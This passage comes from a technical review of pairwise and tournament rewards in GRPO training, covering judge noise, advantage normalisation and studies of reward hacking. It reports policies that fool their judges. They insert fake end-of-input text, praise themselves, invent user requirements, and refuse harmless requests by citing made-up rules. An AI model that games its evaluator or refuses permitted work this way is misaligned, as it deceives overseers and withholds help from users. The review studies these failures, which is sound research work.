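Measuring progress separately from the reward is simpler. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 500 billion parameters, trained partly with GRPO rewards from comparisons with an anchor answer. The preference scores saturated, and the company tracked progress with a held-out Elo rating. With separate measurement, the training opponents can change whenever they become too weak, while the opponents used for measurement stay the same.

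### Learning to beat particular references

A policy can learn what the reference answers tend to lack, even though it can't see them and tailor its answer to each one. If the reference itineraries all come from one model and always leave out prices, adding a price list could win most comparisons, even when the traveller has already paid for everything. The policy's win rate would rise sharply against these references, but much less against references that include prices.

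References from the policy's starting model are especially likely to share such habits. Xu and colleagues prefer these references because the judge then compares similar texts, which should make its judgments more reliable. The texts become less similar as training changes the policy. *Writing-Zero* uses random references that change at every step, so the policy has no fixed set of texts to learn to beat, but these references also share the current policy's habits.

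The ladder of reference answers in *Writing-RL* draws on five models, so the references are less likely to share a weakness. The trained models improved on benchmarks scored by judges other than the one used in training. People who compared answers to 100 writing instructions also preferred the trained models' answers to those of the strongest models trained only to imitate examples. At least part of the improvement was therefore not specific to the references or the training judge.

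A more direct test is to set aside some references of the same quality before training and use them only for evaluation. If the trained policy beat 90% of the references it had trained against but only 70% of the ones set aside, the gap would show how much of its apparent progress depended on those particular opponents.

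## Judge noise and the stability of training

As a policy improves, the pointwise scores of its answers can bunch together until they differ by no more than the judge's random error. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues call this "discriminative collapse". *Pref-GRPO* describes a related problem, the "illusory advantage", in which GRPO turns tiny gaps between scores into large advantages. Both systems use tournaments to address this, but tournaments solve less of the problem than the systems' designers suggest, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

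### Why bunched scores cause trouble

The argument in *Pref-GRPO* starts from the advantage, A_i = Δ_i / σ, where Δ_i is the gap between an answer's reward and the group's mean, and σ is the group's standard deviation. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, is

gradient = (1/σ) × average of (Δ_i × g_i)

where g_i is the change in the parameters that would make answer i more likely. *Pref-GRPO* concludes that the gradient grows as 1/σ when the scores bunch together.

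Bunched scores don't make the update larger, because the standard deviation σ shrinks along with the gaps between the rewards. As long as the rewards differ at all, the squares of the advantages average exactly 1. The problem is that the update doesn't get smaller either, even when the judge can barely tell the answers apart.

The share of the update that comes from noise grows as the true qualities in a group get closer together. Suppose a judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for about 4% of the variance in the scores. At 0.01 it accounts for half, and at 0.002 it accounts for 96%. The advantages have the same overall size in all three cases. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same argument about scores from reward models. *RAGEN-2*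 (2026), on training agents, proves that for a given amount of noise, the random error in the gradient has a lower limit proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples that limit.

There is less evidence about how often this happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues' example comes from a single query. When they trained their travel planner with GRPO and pointwise scores, its win rate stayed at 16.4%, as discriminative collapse would predict. However, the pointwise judge read only the final answers, while the tournament judge also read the reasoning and tool calls.

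The results on research tasks fit this explanation less well. Only 32% of the starting model's test attempts produced a valid answer, mainly because long searches overflowed the model's context. Training with pointwise scores lowered this to 17%, while tournament training raised it to 99%. A judge can tell a finished report from a missing one without a tournament, so if the training groups contained a similar mix of finished and unfinished attempts, bunched scores can't explain why pointwise training failed to fix the problem.

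### What win rates leave unchanged

*Pref-GRPO* argues that win rates help because they spread the rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose four itineraries get pointwise scores of 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. A tournament with consistent verdicts would give them win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which have a standard deviation 33 times as large. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so both sets of rewards give the same advantages: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

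A tournament can also exaggerate small differences. If the judge orders eight answers consistently, the best one gets an advantage of 1.53 even if it is barely better than the rest. Even if the judge picked every winner at random, the squares of the advantages would still average 1. Without ties, the advantages can't all be zero, because no answer can win exactly half of its seven matches. These random advantages tend to cancel out over many prompts, but they slow learning and can make the policy drift.

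If a judge picks the better answer in 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, about 63% of the variance in the win rates of eight answers reflects their true order. If it is right in only 60% of pairs, the share falls to 11%. The advantages are equally large in both cases, so a developer could not tell from their size that the signal had become mostly noise.

### Limiting outliers

Tournaments usually limit the effect of a single unusual score. When raw scores are normalised within a group, and seven itineraries score 0.80 while the eighth scores 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the eighth scored 0.99. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case, in which one outlier above N − 1 equal rewards gets an advantage of √(N − 1), or 3.87 in a group of 16. A strict ranking gives the best answer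 an advantage of 1.53 in a group of eight, 1.63 in a group of 16, and never more than 1.73 in a group of any size.

Win rates don't guarantee this limit. If one answer wins all seven of its matches and the others win three each, the winner's advantage is again 2.65. In a single knockout among eight answers, counting points gives the winner an advantage of 2.02. But when the judge compares every pair, one wrong verdict changes the win rates only slightly, whereas one wrong pointwise score can create an outlier.

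*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training language models to recommend items, with rewards based on the share of people who named each item. When only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list can earn as large an advantage from one vote out of 40 as from a unanimous choice. One run with these rewards became unstable after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the instability is possible but not typical.

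### More accurate ordering or smaller outliers?

If a tournament puts the answers in the same order as pointwise scores, it can help only by changing the spacing of the advantages, mainly by limiting outliers. Any other improvement in the signal must come from a more accurate order. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so the higher-scoring answer gets 1 and the other gets −1. With two answers, a comparison can therefore improve on pointwise scores only by picking the better answer more often or by declaring a tie.

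*Pref-GRPO* tests the effect of converting scores into win rates separately from the effect of using a pairwise judge. Its image generator scored 61.3 before training on a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, and 63.6 after training with pointwise scores. Converting the same scores into win rates raised the result to 64.3, and using a pairwise judge raised it to 69.5. The conversion accounts for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point improvement over pointwise scores. The rest came with a different judge model, so it may reflect a better judge as well as the benefit of comparing images. The conversion also reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark images, so the spacing of rewards may matter more for stability than the benchmark suggests.

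*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of spacing alone in language models. It kept the pointwise reward model but replaced its scores with ranks, giving the best of eight answers an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way to write summaries took only 100 steps to match the reward that ordinary GRPO reached by the end of training. However, these advantages are 1.31 times as large as those GRPO would compute from the same ranks, and Choi and colleagues show that larger advantages add noise to the gradient and make the KL divergence rise faster. Some of the extra speed may therefore come from larger updates, which a higher learning rate would also produce.

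*OpenDeepThink* (2026) describes a system that selects among several solutions without training the policy. It tested the same judge both ways on 500 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The judge assessed both programs correctly in 59.2% of pairs when it saw them separately, and picked the correct one in 86.2% when it compared them. These figures exaggerate the benefit of comparison, because the judge's accuracy on individual programs implies that it gave both the same verdict in about 40% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would raise the 59.2% to about 79%, so comparison still orders the programs more accurately, but by about 7 percentage points instead of 27.

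Some ranking mistakes do more harm than others. In *GRRM*, Yang and colleagues warn that any reversal in the ranking misleads the policy. If the judge swaps the best two of four itineraries, both still become more likely, but the second-best gains more than it should relative to the best. If it swaps the middle two, the worse one becomes more likely and the better one less likely.

Occasional random mistakes seem tolerable. When *Pref-GRPO* reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, the benchmark score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Each image took part in seven comparisons, so independent errors could partly cancel, but errors that consistently favour the same trait would not.

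### Ties, softer verdicts and dropping the division

When a judge can't tell the answers apart, the policy should ideally learn little or nothing from them. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) allows for this by taking the answers that passed a verifier and having a judge sort them into tiers. Answers in the same tier count as tied, and if all the answers tie, every reward from the judge is zero. The method depends on the judge declaring ties when it should, which the judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues rarely did in pairwise comparisons.

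Ties can make matters worse if GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. If the judge declares a tie in 27 of the 28 pairs among eight answers, the winner of the remaining pair gets an advantage of 2 and the loser gets −2. A single doubtful verdict then has a larger effect than winning every match in a tournament with consistent verdicts.

Recording a win as less than 1 doesn't solve this. If Zhou and colleagues compared every pair and recorded each win as 0.9 and each loss as 0.1, every gap between win rates would shrink by a fifth, and the division would cancel the change. Scores that vary with the judge's confidence can change the spacing within a group, but they can't reduce the overall size of its update.

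Without the division, the update depends on how far apart the rewards are. The next table compares the two approaches for groups of eight.

| Rewards | Largest advantage with the division | Standard deviation, which sets the update's size without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores of 0.80, 0.81, … 0.87 | 1.53 | 0.023 |
| Seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81 | 2.65 | 0.003 |
| Win rates, consistent verdicts | 1.53 | 0.33 |
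| Win rates, coin-toss verdicts | varies | about 0.19 |
| Win rates, one decided pair and 27 ties | 2.00 | 0.036 |

Without the division, pointwise scores that are close together produce very small updates. Removing the division helps less with win rates, because a judge that picks winners at random still produces updates about 58% as large as those from a perfectly consistent judge. It does not help with a strict ranking, because the ranks have the same spread whatever the verdicts, so removing the division has the same effect as changing the learning rate. A tournament without the division therefore also needs a judge that declares ties.

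*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that dropping the division improved results when the rewards were noisy scores, but made little difference on mathematics with exact rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also used exact rewards. Its variant without the division scored 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points higher than the standard method in two runs, about as much as the runs differed from each other.

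Removing the division also changes what training maximises. For verifier rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the objective becomes plain average accuracy, with no extra weight on very easy or very hard prompts.

One option between keeping the division and dropping it is to divide by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch of prompts, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* did. This prevents one group with tiny differences from having an outsized effect, and training kept improving. With a 2-billion-parameter model, however, dividing within each group gave better results.

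Tian and colleagues evaluate each answer in two ways and use the disagreement between the results to give the answer a reliability between 0 and 1. An unreliable answer has less influence on the group's baseline, and its advantage can't exceed its reliability. If the whole group is unreliable, the update shrinks. Their experiments used pointwise scores, but a tournament that judges each pair in both orders already produces two evaluations of the pair, and their disagreement could be used in the same way.

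### Scores over a training run

*Tournament-GRPO* has some of the most detailed measurements of how tournament training progresses. Yang and colleagues evaluated their research agent after 600 and 1,100 steps, using the model that had supplied the rewards as the judge. They varied the number of reports in each match and the number of tournaments per prompt. Before training, the agent scored 32.13.

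| Tournaments per prompt | Two reports, step 600 | Two reports, step 1,100 | Four reports, step 600 | Four reports, step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Nine of the ten scores rose between steps 600 and 1,100, but the order of the settings changed almost completely. The best setting at step 600 (three tournaments with two reports per match) was the second worst at step 1,100, and the worst (eight tournaments with four reports per match) became the best. Across the ten settings, the correlation between the earlier and later scores is approximately zero, so choosing a setting by its score at step 600 would have been no better than choosing one at random.

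Yang and colleagues suggest that matches between two reports work better early in training, when the reports differ greatly in quality, and that larger matches work better later. But some of the largest late gains came with two reports per match. They trained each setting only once, so the results can't separate the effect of the format from chance. Evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the differences between settings, because when they evaluated the step-600 models three times with another judge, the scores had standard deviations of 0.1 points or less. But repeated evaluations don't measure the variation between training runs, and a second run could have ended with a very different model.

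The random pairing of reports doesn't seem to explain the swings either. Running more tournaments averages out the effect of the pairings, so if they caused the swings, eight tournaments should have produced a steadier curve than one. With two reports per match, however, the run with eight tournaments was more erratic, though it reached 55.34 by step 1,600. The run with one improved steadily and reached 51.91 after a third pass through the data.

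Pointwise training was no steadier. One pointwise method's score rose from 40.61 to 50.71 between the two measurements, while another's fell from 38.60 to 32.14, almost exactly its score before training. When all pairs were compared, the score rose from 46.25 to 50.57. In eight more tournament runs, with a smaller policy or a different judge, seven scores rose and one fell by half a point. Large declines were uncommon with tournaments, but these results don't show that tournaments make training more predictable.

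Training can be unstable even without a judge. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with exact rewards, using four random seeds. Accuracy was 43% to 47% with two seeds and 7.7% with the other two. Some comparison-based methods have been much steadier. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most methods had a standard deviation of about one point across five runs. The swings in *Tournament-GRPO* are much larger than that, but only repeated runs with the same settings could show how much of them is due to chance.

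### Answer length and diversity

Training runs that reach similar accuracy can still differ in how long their answers are. *QLPO* (2026) repeated GRPO training three times on a 7-billion-parameter model with verifiable rewards. Accuracy was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the average answer length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. Zhou and colleagues trained only one policy for each reward, so chance could explain part of the difference in answer length between their policies.

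A tournament may also make the policy's answers less varied. If one style of itinerary wins slightly more than half of its matches against every other style, training keeps making it more common. Any reward that favours one style has this effect, and the KL penalty normally counteracts it. But a tournament can keep favouring a style just as strongly when the difference in quality is tiny, so the penalty may be too weak to preserve the alternatives.

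One obvious remedy, a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, loses much of its effect under GRPO. An answer that stands out also makes the other answers differ more from it, which raises their bonuses and the group mean that GRPO subtracts. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus, so it has no effect. Gao and colleagues prove that, without the division by the standard deviation, a bonus based on the distances between answers keeps a third of its intended weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

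They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. Under GRPO, the answers lost their diversity in every run. The answers stayed diverse when each was instead credited with its effect on the whole group's reward. The calculation also applies to a diversity bonus added to a tournament reward, although the rewards in these experiments did not come from a judge's comparisons.

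## How a policy comes to exploit its judge

A policy that trains for long enough can learn to produce whatever the judge consistently and wrongly prefers, because consistent errors don't cancel out over many prompts as random errors tend to. Having the judge compare answers instead of scoring them doesn't remove this danger. If its verdicts follow a single underlying score, a fully optimised policy will give the same highest-scoring answers under either method.

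### Where full optimisation ends

Suppose each answer has an underlying score and the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. An answer's expected win rate is the average of this probability over its opponents. A higher score makes an answer more likely to beat each opponent, so the highest-scoring answer also has the highest expected win rate, whoever the opponents are. A policy that fully optimises its win rate on a prompt therefore gives the same answer as one that fully optimises the score.

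That answer includes the judge's mistakes. Suppose a Lisbon itinerary's score is its quality, plus 0.2 if it lists exact tram times. Of two equally good itineraries, the one with tram times wins 55% of comparisons. If inventing the times lowers its quality by 0.1, it still wins 52.5%. Fully optimising either reward produces itineraries with tram times, as long as adding them lowers quality by less than 0.2.

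The two rewards can lead to different policies before either is fully maximised. Against fixed opponents, a win rate stops rising once an answer nearly always wins, while a score can keep growing as the policy exaggerates a feature. These differences matter when a KL penalty or an early stop keeps the policy from fully maximising its reward. The argument also treats each prompt separately, but a small model may have to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, and the two rewards can favour different trade-offs.

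If the judge's verdicts form cycles, no single score for each answer can fit them, and there may be no best answer. Suppose itinerary A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A policy that always gives A usually loses to C, one that always gives B usually loses to A, and one that always gives C usually loses to B. But a policy that gives A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half the time wins half of its comparisons against each of them. Game theorists call this mixture a Nash equilibrium, and no rival policy beats it more than half the time.

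*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) looks for a policy of this kind. In a small test game with three answers, several existing training methods failed to settle on the right mixture. Methods with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model do settle, but on a policy that some rivals may beat more than half the time. *COMAL* solves the game with the penalty, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. This process provably converges to a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, including that the initial policy can produce every answer in the mixture. An ordinary tournament reward has no such guarantee, so the policy could keep moving from one style to the next if the verdicts are cyclic.

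The guarantee covers only the judge's verdicts, which may not favor the better answer. If the judge picks itineraries with invented tram times over any others 55% of the time, the Nash policy always includes invented tram times. Cycles are fairly uncommon with most judges, so the argument from a single score probably describes most of the pressure on a policy.

### A small preference, repeated at every step

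A judge's preference doesn't have to be strong to matter. Suppose a group contains eight equally good itineraries, four of which list tram times. The judge prefers an itinerary with tram times to one without them 55% of the time, and otherwise picks at random. An itinerary with tram times meets three others that have them and four that don't, so the expected win rates are:

With tram times: (3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.55) / 7 = 0.529

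Without tram times: (4 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.50) / 7 = 0.471

The average win rate of itineraries with tram times is 0.057 higher than that of itineraries without them. Because the verdicts are so close to coin tosses, the win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, itineraries with tram times have an average advantage of about 0.15, and those without have about −0.15.

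Chance often hides this gap in a single group. Of the 28 comparisons, 16 are between an itinerary with tram times and one without. The itineraries with tram times win more than half of these 16 in 56% of groups, exactly half in 18%, and fewer than half in 26%. But a training step with 128 prompts and the same split in each group has 2,048 such comparisons. The itineraries with tram times would win about 1,126 of them, 4.5 standard deviations above half.

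Testing the judge on 100 equally good pairs would produce 55 wins for tram times on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a developer could easily attribute the result to chance. Training is a far more thorough test of the judge.

The gap stays at 0.057 whether one or seven itineraries in the group have tram times, so the pressure to include them lasts until nearly all the itineraries do. Early in training, real differences in quality also decide many comparisons. Once the policy's answers are about equally good, a small preference like this may be the only consistent influence on the comparisons.

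### From reward models to reasoning judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for experiments on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one model as a gold standard in place of human judgement, and trained policies against other reward models that imitated it and scored each answer separately. During training, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, notes that the policies over-optimised larger reward models less, and that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

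Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted this design to language models as judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, and used the resulting models as pointwise judges for GRPO training on general chatbot requests. During training, they had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

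Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most policies trained with the immediate judges eventually got the top score of 9 from them, but by the end of training the gold-standard judge scored these policies much lower than it had at their peak. Larger judges delayed the decline, but even one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it. KL penalties of four strengths and rubrics written by the gold-standard judge didn't prevent it either.

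The judges' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the 14-billion-parameter immediate judge reached 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. But only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept improving by the gold standard, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The improvement was another exploit. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, cited invented rules against them and praised its own refusals. The gold-standard judge kept scoring such answers highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The judge's scores therefore no longer measured quality, a risk in any experiment that uses one model to check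 another.

The successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. When the researchers left out this stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, but the policies trained with it returned to scoring well only with their own judge. Imitation may have passed the gold-standard judge's weaknesses on to the small judge, so that answers that fooled the small judge also fooled the gold-standard judge.

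### Exploiting a pairwise judge

Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with pairwise judges, using each answer's win rate within its group as the reward. This directly tests whether a policy can exploit a tournament. The judges, fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of test pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. The researchers measured progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

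The results followed the same pattern as with pointwise scores. The policy trained with the immediate judge showed severe reward hacking, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well with both its own judge and the gold standard by producing answers designed to mislead them.

The researchers then tested whether these answers would mislead a judge that had not supplied the reward. They used Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The table shows the scores, adjusted for style.

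| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

A small model trained to exploit a small judge scored almost as well as o3, a much stronger model, and well above GPT-4.1. Better scores from an unseen judge are therefore not enough to show that a policy has improved. However, GPT-4.1 and the gold-standard judge both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than unrelated judges would.

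The pairwise policy's answers included text made to look like the end of the input and repeated claims that the answer was good. They also added requirements that the user had never stated, which the policy's own answer met and the other answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real requirements. The added requirements could make the other answer look worse only because the judge read both answers together.

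On hard prompts, the pairwise policy scored more than twice as high as the pointwise one. It may have benefited from training on the same kind of comparison the benchmark uses. But its judge was also twice as large, so the result isn't a clean test of whether tournaments encourage stronger exploits.

### How quickly and how deeply policies fool a judge

When problems have known answers, researchers can count how often a judge is wrong. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using judges that read one solution at a time and decided whether its final answer was correct. The judges couldn't see the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "yes" over "no".

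Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each. Where acceptance was measured, the judges always accepted more answers after training. But the policy's average accuracy on separate problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. When the reward came from checking against correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so the judge may not be why it failed to improve in the runs with a judge.

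The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The "fooled" share is roughly the proportion of wrong answers the judge would have rejected at the start but now accepts, averaged over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Correct above wrong | Steps until half fooled | Fooled | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
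|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 19 | 98% | 68% to 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 19 | 99% | 62% to 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 39 | 83% | 60% to 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 83% | 25 | 85% | 59% to 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 44 | 67% | 60% to 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 26 | 82% | 57% to 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | about 190 | 37% | 47% to 58% | 33% |

Policies fooled the more accurate judges less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across all 12 combinations. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. But size did not predict this well across families, since the fooled share for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%.

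Another possibility is that exploitation depends on how much stronger the policy is than the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash quickly learned to exploit a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on mathematics. In both of Wang's planned comparisons, however, the judge was fooled sooner in the combination where it had the larger lead over the policy, in one case 3.5 times as soon. The judge's own ability may therefore matter more than its lead, but 12 combinations are too few to tell. Only one of them had a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

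The answers that fooled these judges were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A pairwise judge might notice the error more easily if another solution in the group gave the correct total of 41, but Wang didn't test comparisons.

### Which flaw the policy finds

A judge may have many weaknesses, but training can reinforce only the ones that appear in the policy's answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

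exposure = N_step × p × f

Here N_step is the number of answers the policy writes in a training step, p is the share of them that follow a given pattern, and f is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 4% of them follow the pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts 60% of those, the policy receives about six undeserved rewards per step.

Their judges compared one answer at a time with a known correct one, and the policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as stray punctuation and bare claims to be correct. The policy produced only 19 of these by itself in about 175,000 answers, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data at different rates. The results show which flaw a policy exploits when it already produces several, but not how often it would discover one without planted examples.

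The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which was also the pattern that fooled the judge most often in only six. Exposure again predicted every case in six further runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up less than 4% of the fine-tuning data. It also predicted correctly in three of four runs where the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule.

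Exposure doesn't predict what happens later. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first one. Once most answers in a group follow the first pattern, it gives an answer little advantage over the others, and a pattern with a higher acceptance rate gets a larger one.

The judge's general accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

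All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. Vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of the answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. A tournament probably doesn't reduce the advantage on easy problems in this way, because the average win rate is one half on easy and hard prompts alike, so any pattern that wins more than half of its comparisons gains on both. But an empty answer has to beat real attempts to win a tournament, which should be harder than persuading a judge that sees only that answer.

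The same reasoning suggests that common habits may be a greater danger in a tournament than rare tricks. If half of all itineraries include tram times, and those itineraries win 55% of their comparisons, training has many chances to reward the habit. A trick that wins 90% of its comparisons but appears in only one of 10,000 answers may never come up often enough for training to reinforce it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a flaw into the judge rather than the policy. A 27-billion-parameter model scored answers against a rubric, one at a time rather than in pairs, and the training software added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen trait (certain words, a specific format, a blessing or self-praise). The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see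 when the two scores began to diverge.

A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of trait and dataset, after 68 to 478 steps. Traits that already appeared in good answers spread sooner. Exploitation began before step 120 in three combinations, two with certain words and one with blessings, where the trait was about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. Exploitation of self-praise began after step 450, and in the first 60 steps the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. When higher-quality answers also tend to earn the bonus, training for quality and training for the bonus may reinforce each other, which makes the flaw harder to notice early on.

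The exploits also affected quality outside the training setup. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus for self-praise and 36.1 after training with it. On a test of instruction following, a policy trained with the same kind of bonus scored 23.7, while one trained without it scored 33.3. Yet on Arena-Hard, which uses pairwise verdicts from another model, the same two policies scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's judge may also reward what the policy had learned to do.

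### When the policy judges itself

A separate judge usually stays fixed during training, so only the policy's answers change. If one model both writes and judges the answers, its standards can change along with its answers. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model with pairwise comparisons. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. Each answer's reward is based on its win rate.

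The model also gets a reward for its verdicts. A verdict earns 1 if the answer it favours has the higher overall win rate, and −1 if that answer has the lower one. This encourages the model to judge consistently, but not necessarily correctly. Suppose three of the four verdicts on each pair favour the more assertive answer and the fourth favours the more accurate one. The overall ranking then follows assertiveness. When the more accurate answer is the less assertive one, the verdict for it earns −1, and training makes such verdicts less likely.

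*SERL* therefore depends on safeguards against specific biases. Comparisons count only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and shorter winners get more credit. Without this rule, summaries grew to an average of more than 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, compared with about 600 with it. Without the balanced order, the model came to prefer whichever answer was second, and its summaries won only 42.5% of comparisons with those of the full method. Without the reward for consistent verdicts, they won 45.3%, so consistency seems to have helped.

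With all the safeguards, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 62.8% of comparisons and its stories in 61.5%. The safeguards prevented two kinds of exploitation, but the evaluators were all language models, so they could share preferences that the safeguards don't cover.

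*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly self-judgement can fail, although with a different method. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem, accepted or rejected them one at a time, and then learned to favour the accepted ones. After two rounds, the share of its answers that it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%.

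The answers had changed more than the judge's standards. When Zhou had the original model judge the wrong answers, it accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after. The new mistakes were neat solutions with incorrect arithmetic, without extra length or odd formatting. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance of wrong answers didn't rise in this way.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without its usual reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less room to accept its own wrong answers. Without reasoning, about 80% of the answers were wrong and the gap reached 74 percentage points. When the model reasoned first, it got about 84% of problems right and the gap was only 9 points. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for stories and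 travel plans.

Models that had taken no part in the training also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers from before training and 92% of those from after it, and a Llama judge went from 48% to 57%. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, the share accepted rose from 44% to 55%.

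## Whether tournament-trained models improve on independent tests

A policy that has learned to mislead its judge will score well on any test that the same judge grades, so a test is more convincing the less it has in common with the training judge. The table lists the kinds of test researchers have used, roughly in order of how much they differ from that judge.

| Who or what does the scoring | What a higher score rules out | What it leaves open |
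|---|---|---|
| The training judge, on new prompts | Memorised answers | Any weakness of that judge |
| Another model from the same family | Quirks of one judge | Preferences that the family shares |
| A model from another developer | Preferences of one family | Weaknesses that many language models share |
| A fixed program, such as an object detector or a length count | Persuasive wording | Everything the program doesn't measure |
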